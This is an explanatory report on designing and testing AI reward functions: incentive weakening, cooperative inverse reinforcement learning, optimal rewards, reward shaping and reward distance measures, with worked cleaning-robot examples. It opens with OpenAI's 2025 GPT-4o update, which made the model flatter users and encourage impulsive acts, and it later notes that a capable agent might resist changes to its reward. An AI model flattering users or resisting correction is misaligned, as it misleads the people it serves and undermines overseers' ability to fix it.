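In April 2025, OpenAI had to publicly undo an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that had made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

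OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose an honest answer scores 5 on the primary signal and 2 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 3 and 5. The honest answer scores higher on the primary signal alone, but the flattering one has the higher total, 8 to 7.

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but not whether the answer was good for them. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which fits a reward that omits something users value. The statement is weaker evidence about how much harm the ratings did by themselves, because the update included other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of each change's effect.

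Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because its automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trial had the same blind spot as the new reward signal, since it also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could revise the reward because it had kept an earlier model to return to. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a fault that lasted less than a week could still affect many people.

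### Weakening the incentive

Economists have found that it can be better not to reward something, even when it is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, use a model of an agent with several tasks to explain why employers often pay fixed wages despite having good measures of output. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe that paper's example of a teacher who, when offered a bonus for test scores, spends more time on test preparation and less on things that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving.

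Suppose a teacher works 40 hours a week regardless of pay, and splits them equally between the two activities when there is no bonus. If each activity is worth the square root of the hours spent on it, the week is worth √20 + √20, or about 8.9. With a bonus for test scores, the teacher spends all 40 hours on test preparation, and the week is worth √40, or about 6.3. The school does better with a fixed salary, even if its tests are perfectly accurate.

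Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. A designer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly, but not for accommodating other drivers. The best reward for speed may therefore be weaker than the designer could make it.

The result is harder to apply to artificial agents. The teacher has some reason to teach problem-solving without a bonus, but the cleaning robot has no reason of its own to protect the varnish. If cleanliness is its whole reward, halving that reward would change nothing, because scaling a whole reward never changes which policy is best. To weaken the incentive, the designer has to add a competing term, such as a penalty for every pass.

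The first four passes raise the dirt reward by 32, 16, 8 and 4, so any penalty per pass between 4 and 8 makes the robot stop after three. Someone who didn't know about the varnish couldn't work out this range, but even a poor guess would help. A penalty of 20 stops the robot after one pass, with a utility of −34, and a penalty of 3 stops it after four, with a utility of −20. With no penalty, it never stops. However, the robot will also leave dirt on tiles that have no varnish to protect.

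Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest adding broad measures of success to a narrow reward. For example, a social network could reward a photo-tagging system for the company's advertising revenue and penalise it for bad publicity. An offensive tag would probably affect both, even if nobody had thought to forbid it.

### An agent that doesn't know its reward

The remedies so far give the agent a definite reward. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a human and a robot who share a reward that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates them as it watches the human act. Because they share the reward, both benefit when the human teaches the robot what it is.

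In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51. If the human were acting alone, their best choice would be two paperclips, worth 1.02. But a robot that expected the human to choose this way would infer only that θ is above 0.5. If it had thought every θ equally likely, it would now estimate 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot understands this to mean that they value the two about equally, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second.

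An uncertain agent can also have a reason to ask questions. Suppose the cleaning robot has made three passes and is considering three more. These would raise the user's utility by 7 if the user doesn't care about the varnish and lower it by 49 if they do. The robot assigns a 10% probability to the user caring, and asking would lower the user's utility by 1.

| Choice | Expected gain for the user |
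|---|---|
| Stop | 0 |
| Make three more passes | 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 49 = 1.4 |
| Ask, and continue only if the user doesn't care | 0.9 × 7 − 1 = 5.3 |

The robot should ask when it puts the chance that the user would object between about 2% and 86%. Below that range, the expected damage is less than the inconvenience of the question, so the robot should carry on. Above it, the user is so likely to object that the robot should stop without asking. A robot that has never considered varnish as something a user might value effectively puts the chance at zero, so it won't ask.

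Missing features seriously limit what uncertainty about utility can do. The dissertation *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* shows that this uncertainty gives an agent an incentive to seek supervision. But it also shows that if a robot following a person's orders has a model of preferences that leaves out something the person cares about, it will keep making some wrong choices however many orders it receives, because it can explain them only in terms of the attributes it knows about.

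### A fixed reward or an uncertain one

The main argument for a fixed, assessed reward is that people can examine it before the agent starts work. If the reward is aligned, the "be all you can be" guarantee applies, and the agent can learn without asking the user anything. The agent also doesn't need a theory of how the user behaves, whereas an uncertain agent does and may misread what the user is trying to tell it. The dissertation found that an agent and a person who communicate through their actions can do extremely well, but can also do arbitrarily badly if they interpret the actions differently.

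Uncertainty also makes planning harder. To find the best joint behaviour, the agent has to solve a partially observable problem in which each hidden state pairs a state of the world with a possible reward, so 1,000 world states and 100 possible rewards give 100,000 hidden states. This problem is far easier than the general one of two agents with private information, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it can still be very hard.

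The argument for an uncertain reward is that assessments are often wrong, and an agent with a fixed reward has no incentive to check them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that a capable agent might resist changes to its reward because they would make it worse at achieving its current goal. An agent that treats its reward as an estimate may accept the correction. Marklund and colleagues' result also counts against fixed rewards for very capable agents, at least when the rewards depend only on outcomes.

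Whether an uncertain agent is better depends on what the designer doesn't know. If they know which attributes matter but not how much, an uncertain agent can ask, and a wrong first guess does less damage. If they know both, as with the cleaning robot's scratches, uncertainty only adds questions and computation. If nobody has listed an attribute, neither kind of agent will protect it on purpose, and the user must rely on limits to what the agent can do and on noticing the damage in time to stop it.

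Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think agents may eventually be able to fill some of these gaps themselves. A person hired to carry boxes walks around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention it, because they know that breaking other people's property is wrong and that they may have to pay for the damage. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need agents that can consult laws and customs in this way. Such an agent might learn that people generally mind damage to their floors before meeting anyone who owns a floor.

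## Choosing a reward by the behaviour it produces

An agent that plans badly may serve the user better with a reward other than the aligned one. Some agents come with a reward that the user can add to but not replace. In either case, a designer can compare rewards by how the agent behaves with each, whether or not they equal the user's expected utility.

### A reward for a short-sighted robot

In the tenant's ten-room flat, with a deposit of 30 at stake, scrubbing every room hard is worth 3.2 more than scrubbing every room gently. But a robot that considers only the next room never starts scrubbing hard, even with an aligned reward, because the first hard scrub loses more value than it gains.

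Suppose the designer instead subtracts a flat 2 from the robot's reward for every hard scrub. This penalty is too small for the first five hard scrubs and too large for the last five. The robot expects 9 − 2 = 7 from scrubbing a room hard and 6 from scrubbing it gently, so it scrubs all ten rooms hard and the tenant gains the 3.2. In a three-room flat, the tenant would lose 5.6 under the same reward. A robot that planned ahead would make the right choice in both flats with the aligned reward.

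Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the best reward for a particular agent in a particular range of worlds. They write about evolution, with an animal's reproductive success in the place of the user's utility. Translated into this report's terms, the designer takes a candidate reward *r*, puts the agent in a world it might face, and lets it learn and act with *r* for its whole working life. The user's utility from the resulting history *h* is *U*(*h*). The optimal reward is the *r* that maximises

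E[*U*(*h*) | the agent uses *r*]

where the average covers the different worlds as well as chance events within each one. Finding this reward is the optimal reward problem.

If the user's own utility is one of the candidate rewards, the optimal reward does at least as well on average as that utility. It can do better when the agent has limits, but Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward other than its designer's.

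The definition also lets the designer judge the agent on facts the agent can't sense. For example, in a workshop with a scratch detector, the designer can test each candidate penalty on brush pressure by counting the scratches that result, while the robot's reward still depends only on pressure and dirt.

### A bird that can't see its food

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird senses its location, whether it is hungry and whether it is on the worm's square. The designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible in 10,000 steps.

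The bird records what each action has led to in each situation and uses these records to plan far ahead. But it treats its current observation as the full state of the world, so it can't keep track of which corridors it has checked since its last meal.

With a reward of 1 per worm, the bird ate about one worm in its life. Singh and colleagues explain that the bird's model "hallucinates" food where it has found food before. A new worm never appears where the bird ate the last one, so a bird that keeps returning there goes hungry.

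They then searched for a better reward of the form

*b*₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + *b*₂ × (1 − 1/*c*)

where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second bracket is 0 for an action the bird took one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten, so it encourages the bird to do things it hasn't done lately. The best weights they found were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for neglected actions.

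| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 per worm | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best weights found | 408.7 |

The best reward weighted exploring far more heavily than eating, although the designer cared only about eating. With this reward, the bird searched the corridors systematically.

The comparison with the designer's own reward makes this look more impressive than it is, because moving at random also beat that reward easily. Sorg and colleagues provide a more useful comparison in a longer test of 200,000 steps. They added a bird with a better model, which kept track of the corridors it had checked. It ate 0.115 worms per step, against 0.0745 for the original bird with the best reward. Changing the reward therefore achieved about 65% of what the better model did. (The same reward earned only 0.041 worms per step in the shorter test, perhaps because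 learning took up more of the bird's life.)

Singh and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping couldn't have produced this change. The bird already plans far ahead, so the shaping terms would cancel within its plans and it would keep going back to the same corridor. Shaping could help the short-sighted robot in the tenant's flat because that robot ignores the later terms.

### Where the advantage disappears

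In another experiment, Sorg and colleagues let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. From some squares, it had to plan eight steps ahead to find a way to eat the worm. Once it could plan that far, no reward beat the designer's own. With no planning, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. At the depths in between, a different reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further.

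They also built a grid with a dark room in the middle, where the bird couldn't tell two squares apart. With a reward of 1 per worm, the bird kept entering the room and coming back out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best reward penalised the bird for being in places where its predictions were often wrong, so it walked around the room.

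Sorg and colleagues then used this reward in a different grid, where a fan blew the bird backwards.

| Reward | Worms per step, dark room | Worms per step, fan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per worm | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Best route that avoids the obstacle | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

A reward that makes up for a flaw in the agent may therefore work in more than one environment, since the agent keeps the flaw when its environment changes. Sorg and colleagues call this evidence small and preliminary.

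Finding a good reward can require testing many candidates. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards in simulation for an agent that had to open boxes to reach food. The best one rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. Some others led the agent to keep the boxes open even more of the time but neglect to eat. A designer can accept such failures in simulation, but not in a product that a customer is using.

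Rewards for exploring can also distract an agent. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent rewarded for unfamiliar experiences stays near a source of random events and neglects its task. The bird's grid had no such source of random events.

### Tuning auxiliary rewards by their results

Designers often have a reward they trust but that seldom gives the agent any feedback, and some rough advice that could give it more. In 2023, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, proposed a way to combine the two automatically. They call the trusted reward primary and the advice auxiliary. The agent trains on

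*w*₁ + *w*₂ × primary reward + *w*₃ × auxiliary reward

where the weights *w*₂ and *w*₃ can vary from state to state, and *w*₁ can also depend on the action.

The method has two levels. At the inner level, an ordinary learning algorithm trains a policy on the blended reward. At the outer level, a second procedure adjusts the weights so that the trained policy earns as much primary reward as possible. Their algorithm, BARFI, works as follows:

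1. Run the agent for a warm-up period on the plain sum of the primary and auxiliary rewards.
2. Train the policy on the blended reward until it settles.
3. Calculate how a small change in each weight would change the policy that training settles on, and how much primary reward this would gain or lose.
4. Adjust the weights to gain primary reward, then return to step 2, starting from the present policy.

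Step 3 would be very slow if the algorithm had to retrain the agent for every possible change. Gupta and colleagues avoid this with implicit differentiation. Suppose a single number θ (theta) describes the policy, and Δ is the average change that training makes to θ. Training settles where Δ = 0. If a weight *w* changes slightly, θ has to change by just enough to bring Δ back to zero, so

dθ/d*w* = −(∂Δ/∂*w*) / (∂Δ/∂θ)

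For example, if Δ = *w* − 2θ, training settles at θ = *w*/2, and the formula gives −1/(−2) = 1/2. If the primary reward rises by 4 for each unit of θ, it rises by 2 for each unit of *w*, so the algorithm should increase *w*. A real policy has many parameters, so the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of a large matrix. BARFI approximates this inverse, which keeps the amount of computation proportional to the number of parameters. The calculation assumes that training settles, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this may need extra care with some learning algorithms.

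The outer level also adjusts the discount factor the agent uses in training, with a small penalty for high values. This favours rewards that produce good behaviour even in a fairly short-sighted agent. Such rewards have to give the agent quick feedback that guides it towards that behaviour.

Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and on MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In most of the tests, the agent received the auxiliary reward for copying a policy known to be good or bad. In one MountainCar test, it received the reward for speed instead, which is only loosely related to success. The table shows the agent's average score. The best score is 500 on CartPole and about 1 on MountainCar.

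| Task and auxiliary reward | BARFI | Plain sum | Potential-based formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, good advice | 487 | 499 | 9 |
| CartPole, bad advice | 476 | 9 | 500 |
| MountainCar, good advice | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar, reward for speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

BARFI clearly outperformed the other methods only in the last row, but it was the only method that did well in all four. A designer who doesn't know whether their advice is good might accept a slightly lower score for that consistency.

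The last column is a poor test of potential-based shaping. The CartPole advice depended on the action, and potentials that depend on the action need a correction. Without it, good advice pushed the agent away from good actions and bad advice pushed it towards them.

In a grid world, the agent received a primary reward of 100 for reaching the goal and an auxiliary reward of 50 for entering the central square. An agent trained on the plain sum of these rewards could keep going back to the centre. BARFI learned to turn the auxiliary bonus into a penalty.

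### When the primary reward is incomplete

BARFI protects the agent from a bad auxiliary reward but not from a bad primary reward. Suppose the cleaning robot's designer sets a primary reward of 10 for a clean floor and an auxiliary penalty of 6, weighted by *w*, for high pressure. The robot scrubs gently if 6*w* is more than 3, so *w* has to be above 0.5.

| Weight on the penalty | Robot's choice | Primary reward | User's expected utility |
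|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Scrub gently | 6 | 6 |
| Below 0.5 | Scrub hard | 9 | 3 |

Any weight below 0.5 is best by the outer level's measure. The method would therefore discard the only term that protects the floor, just as it would discard a misleading one.

In one of Gupta and colleagues' tests, a simulated running robot earned primary reward for moving forward, and the auxiliary reward was a penalty for the force it applied to its joints. When they quadrupled the penalty, only the two-level methods still made progress in learning to run. This is a success if the user cares only about distance, but if the penalty is there to protect the joints, a method that tunes it to maximise distance could wear them out.

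The designer can avoid this by using the aligned reward, including the penalty for pressure, at the outer level. The auxiliary reward can then contain any hints that might speed up learning.

### Adding a bonus to an agent's own reward

Sometimes the user can't rewrite the agent's reward. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a navigation app that benefits when drivers explore quiet roads. The drivers want the fastest route, but the app can offer them coupons. The app is the principal, in the position of the user, and the drivers are its agents.

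They model this as a game with two moves:

1. The user attaches bonuses to particular actions in particular states. No bonus can be negative, and together they can't exceed a budget *B*.
2. The agent sees the bonuses and chooses the policy that maximises its own reward plus the bonuses. If several policies tie, it picks the one the user likes best.

The budget limits the sum of all the bonuses on offer, including any that the agent never collects.

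Suppose the cleaning robot's manufacturer has fixed its reward at 10 for a clean floor, but the user can add a bonus for low pressure. The robot's expected reward is 9 for hard scrubbing and 6 for gentle scrubbing, so a bonus just above 3 makes it scrub gently, while a bonus of 2.9 doesn't change its behaviour. At exactly 3 the expected rewards are equal, and the robot scrubs gently only because of the rule about ties. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that a tiny extra bonus can remove the need for this rule.

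In general, the smallest bonus that works is the value of the agent's favourite action minus the value of the action the user wants, both measured by the agent's own reward.

This calculation uses the robot's current odds of cleaning the floor, so the bonus can fail when those odds change. Suppose the user sets the bonus at 3.5, and then a new brush makes hard scrubbing clean the floor every time.

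| Adjustment | Robot's score, gentle | Robot's score, hard | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 3.5 for low pressure | 6 + 3.5 = 9.5 | 10 | Hard |
| Full penalty of 6 for high pressure | 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 | Gentle |

The chance of a scratch is still one in five, so the user still prefers gentle scrubbing, by 6 to 4. With the full penalty, the robot chooses correctly in both cases because the penalty equals the expected damage. The bonus of 3.5 was only large enough to change the robot's original decision, so the robot chooses wrongly whenever hard scrubbing's advantage in cleaning is worth between 3.5 and 6. A bonus of 6 for low pressure would work as well as the penalty in this single decision, but it needs nearly twice the smallest budget that changes the robot's behaviour today.

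A designer who picks rewards by testing them can make the same mistake. With the original brush, penalties of 3.5 and 6 produce the same gentle scrubbing, so the designer can't tell from these tests which is better. Singh and colleagues' definition avoids the mistake if the designer tests a realistic range of worlds. If half the test runs use the new brush, the penalty of 3.5 gives the user an average of (6 + 4)/2 = 5 per floor, and the penalty of 6 gives 6.

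Whether a small bonus is worth having also depends on whether the user pays for it. A robot's bonus is only a number in its program, but if the agent is a person who wants to be paid, the user must pay. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a model in which the payments come out of the principal's own reward. In that model, a bonus of 3 would raise the user's expected utility from 3 to 6, but paying it would cancel the gain. In Ben-Porat and colleagues' model, the budget is fixed and any unspent part has no value, so the user might as well spend it all.

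### Why the best bonuses are hard to find

When every action has a certain result, the user can obtain any policy that costs the agent no more than the budget. Ben-Porat and colleagues give an example in which the agent makes two decisions in a row. Three of its possible routes are:

| Route | Agent's own reward | User's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's favourite | 8 | 2 |
| Compromise | 7 | 3.5 |
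| User's favourite | 6 | 5 |

With a budget of 1, the user does best by putting a bonus of 1 on the last step of the compromise route. The agent then gets 8 either way, and the user gets 3.5 instead of 2. With a budget of 2, the user could get 5.

The problem is harder when the situations the agent will face depend on chance. Suppose a cleaner will go to one of three equally likely rooms, and the user has a budget of 10.

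| Room | Bonus needed for careful work | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 6 | 9 |
| Bedroom | 5 | 7 |
| Study | 5 | 7 |

The hall offers the most value for each unit of bonus. But a user who starts with the hall has 4 left, which isn't enough for either of the other rooms. It is better to choose the bedroom and the study, which together are worth 14 instead of 9. (Since the cleaner visits only one room, the user's expected gain is a third of these totals.)

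This is the knapsack problem, in which somebody has to pack the most valuable set of objects without exceeding a weight limit. With 50 rooms there are about 10¹⁵ sets to consider. Ben-Porat and colleagues use this correspondence to prove that choosing the best bonuses is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large family of difficult problems. Nobody has found such a method.

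They do find good approximate methods for two kinds of task. The first is shaped like a tree: the agent can reach each state from only one earlier state, although chance may decide which branch it takes. The rooms above are an example. Their algorithm for these tasks, STAR, relies on the fact that the smallest sufficient bonus leaves the agent as well off as it would be without any bonus. Bonuses further along a branch therefore don't affect how large a bonus the agent needs now, so STAR can start at the ends of the branches and work back, calculating the best way to divide the budget among the branches that follow each state.

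STAR keeps the number of divisions manageable by counting the budget in small units and rounding each bonus up. If the user can exceed the budget by 1%, STAR does at least as well as the best possible plan within the original budget. Halving the permitted overspend makes the calculation take about eight times as long.

The second kind of task has a fixed number of steps and no chance events, but the agent may be able to reach the same state by several routes, so STAR could assign conflicting budgets to one state. A second algorithm, DFAR, works back from the end of the task and lists the pairs of totals that the agent and the user could get from each state. It drops a pair if another is better for one party and no worse for the other. At the starting state, it chooses the best pair for the user among those in which the agent loses no more than the budget.

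DFAR finds the exact answer if all the rewards are multiples of some small unit, and otherwise it rounds them. With five steps and a unit of 0.01, rounding requires up to 0.05 of extra budget and reduces the user's utility by at most 0.05.

Ben-Porat and colleagues ran DFAR on 10,000 random five-step tasks, where each action gave each party an independent reward between 0 and 1. Without a budget, the user got 2.5 on average, the same as if actions were chosen at random. With a budget, DFAR did better than its guarantee, and its results approached those of an exhaustive search as the unit shrank. The researchers say they used artificial tasks because real rewards for both parties are hard to obtain.

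Both algorithms also require the user to know the agent's own reward, and a small mistake about it can leave the bonus with no effect. If the manufacturer had set the robot's reward for a clean floor at 11 instead of 10, hard scrubbing would be worth 9.9 to the robot and gentle scrubbing 6.6. The smallest sufficient bonus would then be 3.3, so a user who offered 3.1 would still get scratched floors.

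## Testing an adjusted reward before and during use

Training an agent on a reward and watching what it does can be a misleading test of that reward, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. An agent may behave badly because it learned poorly, even though its reward is right. It may also behave well with a wrong reward as long as its favourite option is available. For example, the robot described earlier would switch to the rough pad if its gentle setting broke.

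### Comparing two rewards without training

A designer could instead compare the reward directly with one they trust. Gleave and colleagues' measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first removes differences that don't affect the agent's choices. Subtracting one reward's numbers from the other's could show a large difference even when the agent would make the same choices, as when one reward is double the other.

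EPIC first removes potential-based shaping. Write *m*(*s*) for the average reward of a step out of state *s*, taking the action and the next state at random. Each step's reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) becomes

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*m*(*s*′) − *m*(*s*) − a constant

If a designer gives a doorway a potential of 5, every step out of it earns 5 less. The average *m* for the doorway also falls by 5, so subtracting it cancels the change. The γ*m*(*s*′) term cancels the change for steps into the doorway.

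EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ (rho) between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps. The correlation is 1 if the rewards rise and fall exactly in proportion and −1 if they move in opposite directions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance.

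*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between rewards that also remove S′-redistribution, the moving of reward between an action's possible results without changing its average. STARC distances replace each action's rewards with their average, remove shaping, scale both rewards to the same size and measure how far apart they are. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* explains that a distance of 0 means the rewards rank policies alike and a distance of 1, the maximum, means they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

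The cleaning robot's single decision shows why the extra step matters. The table compares three rewards with the aligned one. EPIC here gives equal weight to each of the four combinations of dirt reading and pressure.

| Reward | Robot's choice | EPIC distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned reward, doubled | Gentle | 0 | 0 |
| Aligned reward, but 3 for every hard scrub | Gentle | 0.37 | 0 |
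| 10 for a clean floor, no penalty | Hard | 0.27 | 1 |

Under EPIC, the reward that ruins floors is closer to the aligned reward than a reward that changes nothing is. STARC compares averages. Under the aligned reward, these are 6 for gentle scrubbing and 3 for hard scrubbing. Without the penalty, they are 6 and 9. The two rewards rank the actions in opposite orders, so the STARC distance between them is 1. EPIC does better if it weights each combination by how often it occurs when the robot scrubs gently half the time. The last two EPIC distances then become 0.25 and 0.35.

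### What each distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent finds the best policy for one reward, its loss under the other is at most

16*K* × (typical size of the reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

where *K* is at least 1 and grows if the chosen collection of steps underrepresents those the agent will take. With a typical reward of 5, a discount factor of 0.9 and *K* = 1, a distance of 0.01 limits the loss to 8. A distance of 0.27 limits it to 216, which is no use when the agent's total is only around 50. The strength of this bound is that it also covers environments nobody has tested, as long as *K* allows for the steps the agent takes there.

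STARC's guarantee covers any two policies, whether or not they are optimal. If one policy scores higher than another under the reward being tested, the loss from switching to it, as a share of the gap between the best and worst achievable totals, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower limit: for some such pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant times the distance. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the STARC distance is small. EPIC lacks the lower limit, as the harmless reward in the table shows.

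These stronger results apply to one environment at a time. The STARC distance depends on the probability of each outcome, so a designer who moves the robot to a house with different floors has to measure the distance again.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimating the distance is harder in larger environments. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped version of itself. The true distance between the two is 0, but the estimate was 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the exactly opposite reward. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order but were useful for little else.

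Both distances also depend on which steps the designer samples. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this. It matched the true reward in a maze except near one remote spot, which gave more reward than the goal.

| Source of the sampled steps | EPIC distance from the true reward to Mirage |
|---|---|
| Agent moving at random | 0.017 |
| Expert going straight to the goal | 0.00005 |
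| Mixture of the two | 0.397 |

Agents trained on Mirage scored about −30, compared with −5 for agents trained on the true reward. The cleaning robot's rough pad was a fault of this kind.

Later work has tried to reduce the need for wide sampling. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduces DARD, a distance that concentrates on steps that are closer to being physically possible, because EPIC can evaluate a learned reward on steps unlike any in its training data. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, find both EPIC and DARD unreliable when the designer's records cover only a few steps. They also object that STARC's better versions need estimates of long-run value, which can take as much computation as the training the designer hoped to avoid. Their distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the shaping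 step to cope with sparse records, and in their experiments it was better at recognising rewards that came from the same agent.

A reward can be far from the designer's own and still train an agent well. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied methods that repeatedly revise a reward, on two sets of simulated robot tasks. A reward's EPIC distance from the benchmark's reward was almost uncorrelated with the trained agent's rank (−0.08 on one set and 0.08 on the other). The study sampled steps only from a competent policy, and Gleave and colleagues advise against such narrow coverage. But the result fits the example of the hungry bird in the previous section, which ate far more when rewarded for exploring than when rewarded for eating.

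### Where the reference reward comes from

All these distances need a second reward for comparison. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends them when the true rewards are available, which Gleave and colleagues admit is rare outside benchmarks. If the cleaning robot's designer already had the user's expected utility for every combination of features, they could use it as the reward.

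The designer has to average the user's ratings for each combination of features before comparing a reward with them, because ratings of individual floors can make a perfect reward look hardly better than a harmful one. Suppose the robot scrubs gently half the time and the user rates each floor under a bright light. The aligned reward matches these ratings on average but not floor by floor, so its correlation with them over all the floors is only 0.45, which gives a distance of 0.52. The harmful reward, which has no penalty, is at a distance of 0.57.

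A reference is useful even if it takes too much work to use every day. A designer could assess one small house carefully, then compare rewards that take less work with that assessment. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the careful assessment is within 0.05 of the user's true reward and another reward is within 0.1 of the assessment, that other reward is within 0.15 of the true reward.

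Rewards can also be compared by how they rank whole courses of events. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does this with a score called TAC, because training agents in its environments would be too slow. The weakest useful comparison looks only at the action each reward favours. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses the term "best-response distance" for the true reward lost by acting on an estimated reward. This distance is 3 per floor for the reward without a penalty.

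When there is no reference reward to compare against, Gleave and colleagues suggest building several rewards by different methods and trusting the largest group that agree. This helps against independent mistakes but not shared ones, such as every designer forgetting about scratches.

### Inspecting a sample of floors

Structural alignment is easier to test, because the test needs measurements of the hidden attribute instead of a complete second reward. The designer can use the trials described earlier, in which the robot carries out each action in turn and somebody inspects the floors.

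Suppose the reward depends only on the dirt reading and the pressure. An inspector examines 40 floors that read clean after the robot scrubbed them at low pressure, 20 with each of its two pads. Eight have scratches, and all eight were scrubbed with the rough pad. If the pad made no difference, the chance of this would be about one in 600, so the designer should add the pad to the reward's features. Sorting the same floors by what the robot observed, such as wood or tile, tests whether the reward needs to depend on those observations.

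Often the inspector finds no scratches and the designer wants to know how much that proves. If an action scratches a floor with probability *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a scratch is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* runs without a scratch, the designer can therefore put the rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one test in twenty would go so well.

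A scratch lowers the user's utility by 30, so keeping the expected loss below 1 requires a scratch rate below one in 30. Checking this takes 89 runs for each kind of action. If every action passes and those limits are correct, the user loses at most 1 unit of utility per floor to overlooked scratches. This is half the general bound on the loss from reward errors, because an overlooked scratch can only make an action worse than its reward indicates.

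Testing many actions takes more than 90 runs per action because the 5% chance of error on each one adds up. With 20 actions, the designer needs 177 runs per action to be 95% confident about all of them at once. That is 3,540 runs, or nearly 300 hours of scrubbing at five minutes a run. Even when testing a single action, one scratch in the sample raises the number of runs needed to conclude that the scratch rate is below one in 30 from 90 to about 140.

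Measuring damage that the designer already knows about takes even more work. Hard scrubbing scratches one floor in five and has a penalty of 6, but a test of 90 hard scrubs would determine that penalty only to within about 2.5 either way. Getting within 1 would take about 550 scrubs. The robot makes the right choice with any penalty above 3, so the rougher estimate should be precise enough.

The 90 runs also have to resemble the robot's future work. If one floor in a hundred is old pine that scratches at every touch, there is a 40% chance that 90 runs on randomly chosen floors will include no pine. The average loss would be only 0.3 per floor, well within the designer's limit, but somebody with a pine floor would lose 30. To promise that person a loss below 1, the designer would need 90 runs on pine. If damage builds up, as on the waxed floor that scratches at the second hard scrub, each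 run has to include the whole sequence of actions.

### Watching for change

A reward that passed these tests can stop being aligned when something changes.

The designer can have the robot log every combination of settings it uses and stop when it reaches one that nobody has tested. An unexpectedly high reward is also a warning sign. With the soft pad, the robot can average at most 6 per floor, so if its average rises to 9, someone should find out why before treating the rise as an improvement.

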